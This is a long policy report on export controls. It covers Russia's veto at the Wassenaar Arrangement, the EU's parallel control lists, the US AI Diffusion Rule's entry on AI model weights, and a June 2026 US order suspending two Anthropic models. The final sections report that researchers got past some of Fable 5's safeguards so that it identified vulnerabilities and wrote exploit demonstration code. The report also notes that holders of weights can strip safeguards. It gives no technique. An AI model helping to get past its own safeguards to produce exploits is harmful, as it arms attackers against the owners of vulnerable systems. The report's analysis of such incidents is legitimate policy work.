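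The European Commission has been more careful in its formal documents. In its January 2024 White Paper on export controls, it referred to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies, as National Law Review notes. In the memorandum accompanying its 2025 control list, it attributed the small number of changes that the export control regimes had agreed in 2024 to "the behaviour of Russia", but did not name any blocked proposal.

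The Commission also gets its information about Wassenaar second-hand, from the 26 EU countries that belong to the Arrangement. The EU itself is a full member of only one regime, the Australia Group on chemical and biological items, according to a European Commission report of July 2026. The 26 governments cannot say much in public, because the Initial Elements make the members' discussions confidential.

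The official record is therefore the chair's annual statement, which lists what the members agreed. The Wassenaar Arrangement's statement for December 2025 is two pages long and doesn't mention a failed proposal. Molnár (2026), the head of its secretariat, was equally discreet in his *General Debate Statement* at an Arms Trade Treaty conference in August 2026, where he said the lists "are updated annually".

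It is unclear exactly which proposals Russia vetoed, or whether it was always the only country objecting. A government with doubts about a control can stay silent if it expects Russia to object.

The other members' behaviour is better evidence of a veto than their statements. During 2024 about ten of them adopted controls on much the same technologies, and SIPRI's researchers say that the items states have controlled in this way had been "proposed and discussed" within the Arrangement. So many governments are unlikely to have arrived at such similar lists within months without working from common drafts. There is good evidence that a veto took place, but its exact scope is not well established.

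CSIS describes Russia as wanting to preserve its international status, make sure the group is not directed against it and block proposals that could harm its interests. Sanctions may have given Russia a more specific motive, which CSIS does not mention. Since 2022 the EU has banned exports to Russia of everything on its dual-use list, with some exceptions. Wassenaar entries go onto that list, so Russia would have extended the embargo against itself by agreeing to a new one. This is an inference from the rules, but it would explain why Russia accepted new entries in 2017 and not after 2022.

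### What the members still agree on

The Wassenaar Arrangement still meets and amends its lists. Because of the pandemic, its plenary of November and December 2022 was the first since 2019, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022). The members have met every year since. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) records that the lists were "updated and improved", the phrase the chair had used a year earlier.

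In December 2025 the members revised the entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also deleted entries on certain temperature sensors and underwater lights, which they no longer thought militarily significant. Russia has little reason to veto the relaxation of a control, and many of the changes that the EU adopted from the regimes in 2026 were relaxations. For example, rechargeable battery cells now need a licence only above 500 watt-hours per kilogram, up from 350.

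The next plenary is due in Vienna in December 2026, the Arrangement's thirtieth year.

Admitting new members has been harder. Montenegro, a NATO member and EU candidate, began its application about ten years ago and says it has met all the formal conditions. According to a Montenegrin government document, Russia "has been obstructing the process of accepting new members for some time". Radio Free Europe reported this in an article republished as The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). The Russian embassy did not answer Radio Free Europe's questions.

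Albania is in a similar position. The European Commission has said that one participating country is blocking its accession, without naming the country. The members reviewed the pending applications in December 2025, and the chair's statement listed no admissions.

Montenegro's law already refers to both Wassenaar lists, so the veto has not weakened its controls. But the veto excludes Montenegro from exchanges about refused exports and from negotiations over the lists it applies.

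### Parallel national controls

In 2024, governments that wanted the blocked controls began adding them to their national lists. The 2024 dates in the table come from CSIS, and the table also includes the EU and British measures that followed. It omits a few revisions, such as those of Spain, Australia and Norway, for which CSIS gives less detail.

| Date | Who | Technologies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2024 | France | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
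| 11 March 2024 | United Kingdom | Quantum computing, semiconductors, additive manufacturing (3D printing) |
| 19 June 2024 | Canada | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| 1 July 2024 | Italy | Semiconductors, quantum technologies |
| 6 September 2024 | United States | Quantum computing, chipmaking equipment, an advanced transistor design, additive manufacturing |
| 7 September 2024 | Netherlands | Advanced chipmaking equipment |
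| 8 September 2024 | Japan | Semiconductors, quantum computing, scanning electron microscopes |
| 15 November 2025 | EU | First EU-only entries, including quantum computers and high-performance chips |
| 16 December 2025 | United Kingdom | Entries similar to the EU's |
| 20 November 2026 | EU | More data-centre chips and chipmaking equipment, some materials and other items |

These controls are plurilateral, meaning willing states adopt them in parallel without a regime's consensus. Officials and analysts have called the approach "Wassenaar minus one". Japan described its measures as a supplement to the Arrangement. Norway stressed that the controls would work only if as many countries as possible introduced the same ones, since buyers could otherwise get around them.

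Such gaps matter even more inside the EU because of the single market. If France controls a component for quantum computers and a neighbouring member state does not, a French manufacturer can send the component to its subsidiary there, and the subsidiary can export it to a customer outside the EU. Neither step requires a licence. Dombrovskis used this risk to argue for a single EU list. Hogan Lovells counts at least seven member states with national lists, which may differ in wording, legal form and coverage.

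EU law provides a partial remedy. Member states report their national lists to the Commission, which publishes them, and Article 10 of the Dual-Use Regulation then lets other member states require licences for the same items. The neighbour in the example could use France's entry without drafting its own, but it would have to choose to do so. The July 2026 edition of the Commission's compilation contains lists from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026), so national lists have remained in use after the first EU-wide entries.

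### The US licence exception

On 6 September 2024 BIS created a licence exception to the new US controls for exports to countries with equivalent controls. It covered 24 technologies and eleven countries (Japan, Australia and nine in Europe), though not every country qualified for every technology.

Suppose an American firm sells a controlled quantum component to a laboratory in Tokyo. If BIS has accepted that Japan controls the same component, the firm can ship it without applying for a licence. Japanese officials will then decide whether it can go on to a third country. If Japan has no equivalent control, the American firm has to apply.

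Under this system, a country that wants easier access to American technology adopts the control, and BIS decides, without a vote, whether that country's version is close enough to the American one. This is much faster than a plenary, and no outsider can block it. It also gives the United States far more power over the content of the controls than it has in the Wassenaar Arrangement, where its request to delete the intrusion software technology entry failed in 2016.

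CSIS points to two weaknesses in controls adopted without consensus. Governments have to know which companies in which countries make the technology, because omitting an important supplier from the list of partners leaves a gap. And if partners do not adopt equivalent controls, the United States may fall back on unilateral measures that apply beyond its borders. It already applies its foreign direct product rule to goods that companies abroad make with American technology, most prominently against the Chinese company Huawei.

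### How the EU lists items without a regime decision

Article 17(1) of the Dual-Use Regulation lets the Commission amend the EU list only in line with treaties and with commitments that member states have "accepted as members of the international non-proliferation regimes and export control arrangements". In practice, these commitments had been the changes that the regimes adopted, so the Commission had no basis for adding items that Russia had blocked at Wassenaar.

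The Commission proposed a way round this in the White Paper. Article 17(1) refers to commitments that member states have accepted, and does not require a regime to have adopted them. If the member states declared that they had accepted a control as members of Wassenaar, the Commission could treat the declaration as a commitment.

EU ministers discussed the idea on 30 May 2024 and asked for further analysis of an act that would add such items "temporarily". In the end the EU passed no new law and used Article 17(1) as it stood:

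1. On 23 May 2025 the member states informed the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement".
2. The Commission sent the documents to the European Parliament and the Council in June and consulted the member states' export control experts.
3. It adopted the new list on 8 September 2025, and neither Parliament nor the Council stopped it.
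4. The list took effect on 15 November 2025, the day after publication, as the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025).

The procedure took less than six months from the declaration, whereas CSIS estimated that a new Wassenaar entry can take up to three years. The comparison overstates the EU's speed, because the members had already discussed the items in Vienna. Although the ministers used the word "temporarily", the regulation has no end date.

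An exporter who needs a licence for one of the new items could challenge the legal reasoning by arguing that, without consensus, a promise made by some Wassenaar members is not a commitment they accepted "as members". The Commission answered in its memorandum that its power includes commitments which the Arrangement has "not yet" added to its list. That is a broad reading, since some of these items may never be added. Cyprus belongs to the EU but not to Wassenaar, so it cannot have accepted anything as a member of the Arrangement, though the words "also as" may be there to cover this. Still, all 27 governments accepted the commitments and neither Parliament nor the Council blocked the result, so the institutions most likely to object have let the reading stand.

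The Commission's power to amend the list also has a time limit, initially five years from September 2021. In July 2026 the Commission asked for a tacit extension of another five years. The power evidently continued, because the Commission adopted the next list on 14 September 2026, just after the first period ended.

### The 500 series

The last three digits of an EU entry's number show where the entry came from. Those below 100 come from Wassenaar, such as 4A005, the equipment entry for intrusion software. The 100s to 400s belong to the missile, nuclear, biological and chemical weapons regimes. Entries not based on a regime decision are in the 500s, such as 3A501 for chips, and lawyers call them the 500 series.

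The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025) summarises the 2025 update, listing quantum computers and their cooling systems, lithography and etching equipment for making chips, high-performance chips, heat-resistant coatings and metal 3D printers. This is probably the closest public list of what Russia blocked, but it is inexact because it also includes ordinary changes from the export control regimes, and some items may have failed to reach consensus for reasons unrelated to Russia.

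On 15 April 2026 the member states accepted a second set of commitments, which became part of Regulation 2026/2288. The 2025 chip entry applied from 6,000 in Total Processing Performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's peak computing power. The new entry lowers that threshold to 1,600 for data-centre chips with a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's advanced circuitry. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 needs a licence only if that area is about 405 square millimetres or less.

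The 2026 regulation also covers equipment for several steps of extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuit patterns, and tools for cleaning single wafers. It adds seven other items, including high-voltage power semiconductors, machines for 3D-printing explosive devices, know-how for certain gas turbine compressors, and a ceramic composite reinforced with mullite fibres. The Wassenaar members had updated an entry on ceramic composites in December 2025, so they can agree on part of a subject while the EU controls another part alone.

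The EU also narrowed one of its entries after a year. Quantum computers are still on the list, but the general entry for computer technology no longer covers the know-how for developing, producing or using them. Separate controls remain on the know-how for developing or producing some of their main components. Wassenaar's members took four years to exempt bug reports from the intrusion software controls. The EU had fewer governments to persuade and could correct its entry without Russia's agreement.

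The 500 series has spread beyond the EU. The United Kingdom adopted similar entries in December 2025, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025). Norway copies the EU list into its own regulations, so the 2026 additions should apply there too, as Mondaq's *EU Updates Annex I To The Dual-use Regulation* (2026) explains. The EU's ban on dual-use exports to Russia also covers the 500 series. If Russia meant its veto to stop the EU's embargo from growing, the veto no longer does so.

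A common list may also protect smaller governments. Under American pressure, the Netherlands restricted the Dutch company ASML's exports of chipmaking machines to China. According to Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*, the Commission wants to prevent member states from facing such pressure alone.

### Expulsion, a new regime or coordinated licensing

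CSIS considered three ways of getting round the veto in late 2024, after the first national controls but before the 500 series.

Expelling Russia would be the most direct option, but Russia would have to agree to its own removal. CSIS cites the South American trade bloc Mercosur's indefinite suspension of Venezuela in 2016 as a rare example of a comparable step. It also warns that trying to expel Russia could alienate other members, turning "minus one" into "minus several".

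The other members could instead leave and found a new regime. But dissolving the Arrangement could undermine the many national laws that rely on its lists. The lists also matter to non-members such as Taiwan, which has adopted similar controls. European governments also fear that the United States would aim a new regime openly at China, which could damage their trade. India and Turkey, which are current members, might not join.

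The remaining option is to keep the Arrangement and coordinate licensing outside it, as the US exception does. CSIS reports that experts see this as the future of export controls, though it has the weaknesses described above. It also depends on cooperation between Washington and its allies, which is not guaranteed. SIPRI's researchers found that Western arms embargoes on Russia became less coordinated in 2025 because US policy changed.

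Industry was divided as well. The German engineering association VDMA, with more than 3,600 member companies, wanted governments to apply the proposals discussed in Vienna whether or not Russia vetoed them. Two Swedish industry groups preferred a separate EU regime.

The EU has since done roughly what VDMA asked for, keeping the Arrangement as a place to discuss proposals but no longer treating a failed vote as final. This works as long as experts from all member states, including Russia, keep producing usable drafts in Vienna. SIPRI's researchers say the regimes still advanced their technical discussions in 2025. But Russia now has less reason to take part in them, because it knows other members may adopt a text it has rejected.

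### Whether the new lists cover AI models

AI models and model weights are not among the additions that the University of Liège lists for 2025 or that National Law Review describes for 2026, nor among the technologies that CSIS names in the national controls of 2024. CSIS mentioned efforts to bring "highly advanced artificial intelligence applications" into the Wassenaar framework, but the chair's statement for December 2025 does not refer to AI.

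The new controls affect AI mainly through hardware. Developers train and run large models on the kind of data-centre chips that the EU added to its control list in 2025 and 2026. An exporter may therefore need a licence for the chips but not for the model that runs on them.

The closest thing to weights on the 2026 list is an entry for technical databases used in equipment against improvised explosive devices. The database enables this equipment to send radio signals that set off a bomb early or stop it from exploding. Like a model's weights, the database is a file that gives a machine a dangerous or useful ability. But it has one narrow military purpose, so it is much easier to describe in a control list than a model that also has ordinary civilian uses.

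## The US control on AI model weights, 2025–2026

The United States added AI model weights to its own control list before the EU adopted its first entries without Russia. On 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an interim final rule usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule mainly limited where large numbers of advanced chips could go, but it also created an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091. This entry came directly below the one on know-how for developing intrusion software.

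Unlike in 2015, BIS did not publish a draft first. It gave companies until 15 May 2025 both to comment and to start complying. It never enforced the rule, so 4E091 shows how a government might write a control on weights but not how well one works.

### What the entry covered

Entry 4E091 covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) or more operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication. The count included the first long training run, called pre-training, and all later training, such as fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to particular tasks. It excluded the operations used to collect and prepare the data.

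BIS explained how to count training operations using the simplest kind of network, a single layer with N weights. Each item of training data takes about 2N operations to produce an answer and 4N to correct the weights, so training on D items takes about 6ND operations. By this formula, a model that uses a trillion weights on every fragment of text would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion fragments.

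A developer could have tried to stay below the threshold by training a small model on the output of a large one. If more than 10 per cent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training it too.

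The control exempted published weights, in line with the usual US rule on published information. BIS also justified the exemption by saying that it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. One benefit it mentioned was research by small independent groups on defences against cyberattacks.

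Closed models weaker than the best open one were exempt as well, because anyone planning to misuse a model could download the open one instead. The entry set the threshold at the number of operations a developer using the most efficient published methods would need to match the most advanced published model on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". A closed model trained with fewer operations needed no licence under 4E091.

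A company could also fine-tune an open model and keep the result private. The new model stayed exempt unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the number needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. (BIS's introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the entry itself has 2.5.)

### Who could receive the weights

The licence requirement applied to every country. A licence exception allowed exports to companies headquartered in the United States or 18 other places. These companies had to store the weights under specified security measures and outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. BIS would apply a presumption of refusal to exports to companies headquartered anywhere else.

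Seventeen of the 18 places were Wassenaar members, and the other was Taiwan. BIS left out the remaining 24 members, including Poland, Switzerland and India, so Wassenaar membership did not entitle a country to the weights. BIS chose the 18 because they had measures against diversion and companies likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared interests.

Unlike the 2015 draft on intrusion software, the rule let permanent employees of any nationality work with the weights without a deemed export licence if their company was headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 places.

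The entry also applied to weights produced abroad. If an Indian company trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations in Mumbai, on chips subject to US controls, it would have needed a US licence to send the weights to a customer in Brazil or to another company in Mumbai. BIS extended the control to these weights through a new version of the foreign direct product rule, which it had already used against Huawei. It reasoned that nobody could train such a model without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology.

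Customers everywhere could still use the most advanced models over the internet, because the rule placed no new restrictions on remote access. The US government did not restrict remote access until June 2026, with its order on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Why BIS counted operations

BIS called training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, a "reasonable proxy" for the model's performance. It relied on research showing that performance depends largely on the number of weights, the amount of data and the compute. Researchers disagreed about whether adding weights or adding data mattered more, but they generally agreed that more compute goes with better performance for a given model design. Developers also set a compute budget before training, so they know the figure early. BIS added that it would consider better measures as they became available.

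BIS based the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations as much on which models it could still control as on how dangerous they were. It wrote that models below the threshold had already "shown concerning capabilities". But their weights were stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models, so a control would have been ineffective. Government experts expected the next generation, trained with about 10²⁶ operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

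BIS cited an assessment by the US intelligence agencies that AI models could support "powerful offensive cyber operations", along with advanced military uses, weapons of mass destruction and mass surveillance. It warned that someone who held the weights could more easily remove the developer's safeguards and build AI agents capable of advanced cyberattacks. But 4E091 did not require anyone to test whether a model could attack a computer.

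### One model, classified four times

Suppose a Californian company is developing a closed model, and a bank headquartered in São Paulo wants a copy of the weights for its own servers. Brazil is not among the 18 places, so if the entry covers the model, the company would need a licence, which BIS would probably refuse.

| Stage | Operations so far | Operations needed to match the best open model | Licence needed under 4E091? |
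|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training ends | 9 × 10²⁵ | Fewer than 10²⁶ | No |
| The company trains the model further on programming | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Fewer than 10²⁶ | Yes |
| A competitor publishes a larger open-weight model | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | No |
| The company trains its model again | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

At the third stage, the Californian model no longer needs a licence, even though the model has not changed. BIS intended this because it thought restricting a model was pointless when the public could download a stronger one.

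The larger open model does not automatically have this effect. If its developer had trained it inefficiently, and others could match it with 9 × 10²⁵ operations using published methods, the Californian model would still need a licence. However, BIS specified that the number, once set, should not fall as methods improved, so that an exempt model would stay exempt.

The comparison could also exempt a closed model that should be controlled. BIS observed that developers of closed models get more capability from the same compute because they have better, unpublished methods. With such methods, the Californian company's 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations might produce a model stronger than the open one, but it would still be exempt because the entry compared operations and did not test the closed model's capability.

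The open model also raises the fine-tuning allowance to a quarter of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, or 5 × 10²⁵, twice the previous limit. Another company could use 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train the open model to break into networks, keep the result secret and export it without needing a licence under 4E091, though US rules on embargoed countries and dangerous end users would still apply.

### A number in place of a description

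Whether the 2013 entries cover a product often depends on the disputed words "specially designed". Under 4E091, a developer could mostly determine whether a model was covered by adding up the operations used to train it, much as a computer maker checks a machine against the Wassenaar limit in teraflops. 4E091 therefore avoided the questions the 2013 entries raised about debuggers, malware sandboxes and emailed bug reports.

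The threshold was clear, but the number of training operations has no necessary connection with harm. A model that only forecasts the weather would have needed a licence if trained with 10²⁶ operations, while a much smaller model built for hacking would not.

Exporters also had to use judgement in applying the exemption for weaker models, because BIS did not name the "widely used benchmarks" or define how to combine them. They could rely on any published BIS guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to classify a model.

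Entry 4E091 had no counterpart to the exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response that the Wassenaar members added in 2017. Those exemptions appear in the entry just above but do not extend to 4E091. A Polish hospital network that wanted to look for flaws in its systems by running a controlled model on its own isolated machines would have faced a presumption that a license would be refused. It could have used the model remotely, but only by sending the developer details of its weaknesses.

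### Does compute measure hacking ability?

BIS relied on research about general performance, which supports using compute to measure hacking ability only if hacking ability rises with general performance. That is plausible for models that learn programming along with everything else, but less so for a model whose developer has concentrated on cyberattacks, because two models trained with the same number of operations may have learned quite different things.

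The relationship between training compute and capability also holds only for a given model design, as BIS acknowledged. As methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses more of the dangerous models. The entry could release closed models from control automatically as open models improved, but BIS would have had to write a new rule to cover a small model that proved good at carrying out cyberattacks.

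Finally, the count includes only the operations used to train the model. A person who has the weights can connect the model to hacking tools and let it work on a target for longer without changing that count.

The best defence of using compute as the criterion is that developers know the figure before the model exists and can plan exports around it, whereas they can measure hacking ability only afterwards. The result of a hacking test also depends on the tester's skill and effort, and a company that wants to avoid a licence has a reason not to try very hard. BIS was also trying to address biological weapons and military uses with the same entry, and a general measure suited those better than a test of one skill. These are good reasons to use compute to decide which models a government should examine, but not to use it as the only test of whether a model can attack computers, because it would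 miss small, specialised models.

### From non-enforcement to rescission

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule in the meantime.

The rule, including 4E091, remained in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months after the instruction not to enforce it, but many accounts treat that instruction as the end of the rule. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* has this error in its headline, although its text describes the instruction correctly. The risk-research company Kharon wrote that BIS had "scrapped" the rule.

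In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the Commerce Department's press release on not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. The GAO decided on 12 May 2026 that the order not to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The GAO cited Commerce's statement that its decision would have a "significant positive impact" on the market as evidence that the order was more than an internal instruction. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in force and advised exporters of covered weights to keep checking their transactions against it, because the government has five years to bring a case.

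BIS (2026) announced the replacement on 15 November 2026. The new rule took effect on publication four days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). It formally rescinded the regulations that had implemented the AI Diffusion Rule, which had "never been enforced", according to the new rule's text as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

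BIS does not appear to have replaced 4E091 with another control on weights. The main changes listed in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) concern chips, chip manufacturing and data centres. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will give companies headquartered in China, or in other embargoed countries, more computing power than roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. US controls may therefore affect a Chinese company that wants to train a large model on rented chips abroad, but an American company no longer needs a licence under 4E091 to export the weights of its own model.

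BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS can legally change this position without new legislation, since a bill to extend its authority to remote access had not passed. The same doubt could apply to controls on remote access to a model, where the customer does not receive the weights either.

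The threshold itself is still in use outside the United States. China's draft controls of October 2026 also start at 10²⁶ operations.

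## The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Entry 4E091 had not restricted remote use of models, but a Commerce Department order on 12 June 2026 required a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, two new models from the American developer Anthropic. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody, and Commerce lifted the requirement 18 days later. Within three days of the order, Katie Moussouris, who had helped the United States renegotiate the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software, compared it with those controls.

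### From the executive order to the shutdown

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. By late June the government had not published the scheme's procedures or defined which models it covered.

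Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had filters against dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and met no objection.

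On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, at 1 p.m. Washington time they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details.

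The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required a licence for access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including foreign nationals employed by Anthropic. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

Anthropic disabled the models for Americans too because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A company can apply the deemed export rule when it shows controlled source code to an engineer in its office, because it knows who the engineer is. Anthropic could not apply the same rule at a few hours' notice to the hundreds of millions of people who had access to Fable 5.

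On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The controls on Fable 5 remained, so the version with fewer safeguards became available again first, to users the government had approved.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an extra filter. According to a National Law Review account written after mid-July, Mythos 5 was still available only to approved US institutions. Anthropic no longer needed a licence but was coordinating with the government on who else could have access.

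### How a private letter can impose a control

An "is-informed" letter is a form of catch-all control in which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Most export controls instead apply to everyone who ships a listed item.

Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to particular Chinese buyers, and they often come before a public restriction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). In April 2025 BIS used one to require licences for Nvidia's H20 chip exports to China. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, and its securities filing is the only public record of the requirement. BIS reversed its position that July without publishing anything.

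Commerce did not publish the letter to Anthropic either. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the fullest account of its two legal grounds:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- The Export Administration Regulations let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

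The 2018 Act also contains a procedure for identifying emerging technologies, with interagency review and public notice. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter that Representative Sam Liccardo's office published, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed this procedure. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was necessary. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that is-informed letters do not need the sign-off from other departments that licence applications do. This may be true of the letters in general, but it doesn't explain why Commerce could rely on the 2018 Act while skipping its procedure.

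The military intelligence provision is tied to particular countries, but the order applied to foreign persons worldwide. Commerce could argue that only a worldwide requirement prevents diversion, because anyone with an account in Canada can pass the models' answers to Beijing, but the same argument would justify worldwide controls on almost any online service. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for seeing a risk, but calls the breadth of the requirement unprecedented.

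It is also unclear what item Commerce thought it was controlling. If the models counted as "technology", they had to be needed for developing, producing or using something else, and Lutnick did not say what. Intrusion software was an obvious candidate, but the US entry on technology for intrusion software exempts vulnerability disclosure and incident response, as the Wassenaar members had agreed in 2017. Lutnick's letter relied on neither that entry nor 4E091, the unenforced entry on model weights.

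### Whether using a model is an export

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that letting a customer use software on the provider's servers was not an export, as long as the customer received no technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions since, and BIS still had them on its website when it wrote to Anthropic.

Suppose a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to draft part of a program. Under the earlier opinions, only the answer could be an export, and only if it contained controlled information. Lutnick's letter treated the access itself as a release of the model. Tech Policy Press points out that the US built its export rules around transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another, while a model like this is a service that people can use at any time.

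Mayer Brown reads the Remote Access Security Act, a pending bill that would extend BIS's authority to remote access, as a sign that BIS does not already have that authority. The bill is reasonable evidence of this but not proof, since legislators sometimes spell out powers that an agency already claims. The firm also offers a narrower reading of the order, in which BIS was concerned with the models' offensive output and was not claiming jurisdiction over AI models in general.

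A court could have settled some of these questions. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, sued the US government in Washington. Its developers included Canadians working from Canada, and the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

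In its complaint, Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion also argued that no export control classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers as saying that the case "was never just about Legion", but the dismissal left the question of remote use undecided.

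### The government's case

White House AI adviser David Sacks gave the main public defence of the order in a post on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past Fable 5's guardrails, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration had issued the order reluctantly and hoped to see Fable 5 back on general release soon (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

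The strongest part of the government's case is the capability of the model behind the safeguards. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks for testing hacking ability. Since Fable 5 is the same underlying model, anyone with an account who got past all its filters would have had those abilities. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market reached this level.

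Semafor, as cited by Nolan, reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with it. If the suspicion was well founded, it would explain both the 90-minute deadline and the reference to foreign military intelligence, but the government has published no evidence for it.

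### The case against the order

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one, despite safeguards meant to block such work. Anthropic objected that this fell far short of Mythos's full ability. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-source Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration.

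Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and in its statement of 12 June it had mentioned only "minor vulnerabilities" and not the exploit code. But outsiders could also test the models it compared, and the government did not publish a comparison of its own. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

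Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to narrow bypasses, so a government that recalled a model for each one would stop nearly all new releases. It still supported letting officials block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

On 14 June security professionals led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to have the government lift the controls and commit to an open, scientific process for assessing AI risks. They wrote that models of the Mythos class were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* reports that the letter had 54 signatories at first, and PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts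 Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* gives a later count of more than 120.

### Moussouris's argument from the 2013 controls

Moussouris, who signed the open letter, had seen the evidence. Anthropic had privately given her the Amazon report and asked for her opinion, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. She runs Luta Security, which helps organisations handle vulnerability reports. She created the first bug bounty programmes, which pay researchers for reporting flaws, at Microsoft and the Pentagon, and co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which she was criticising.

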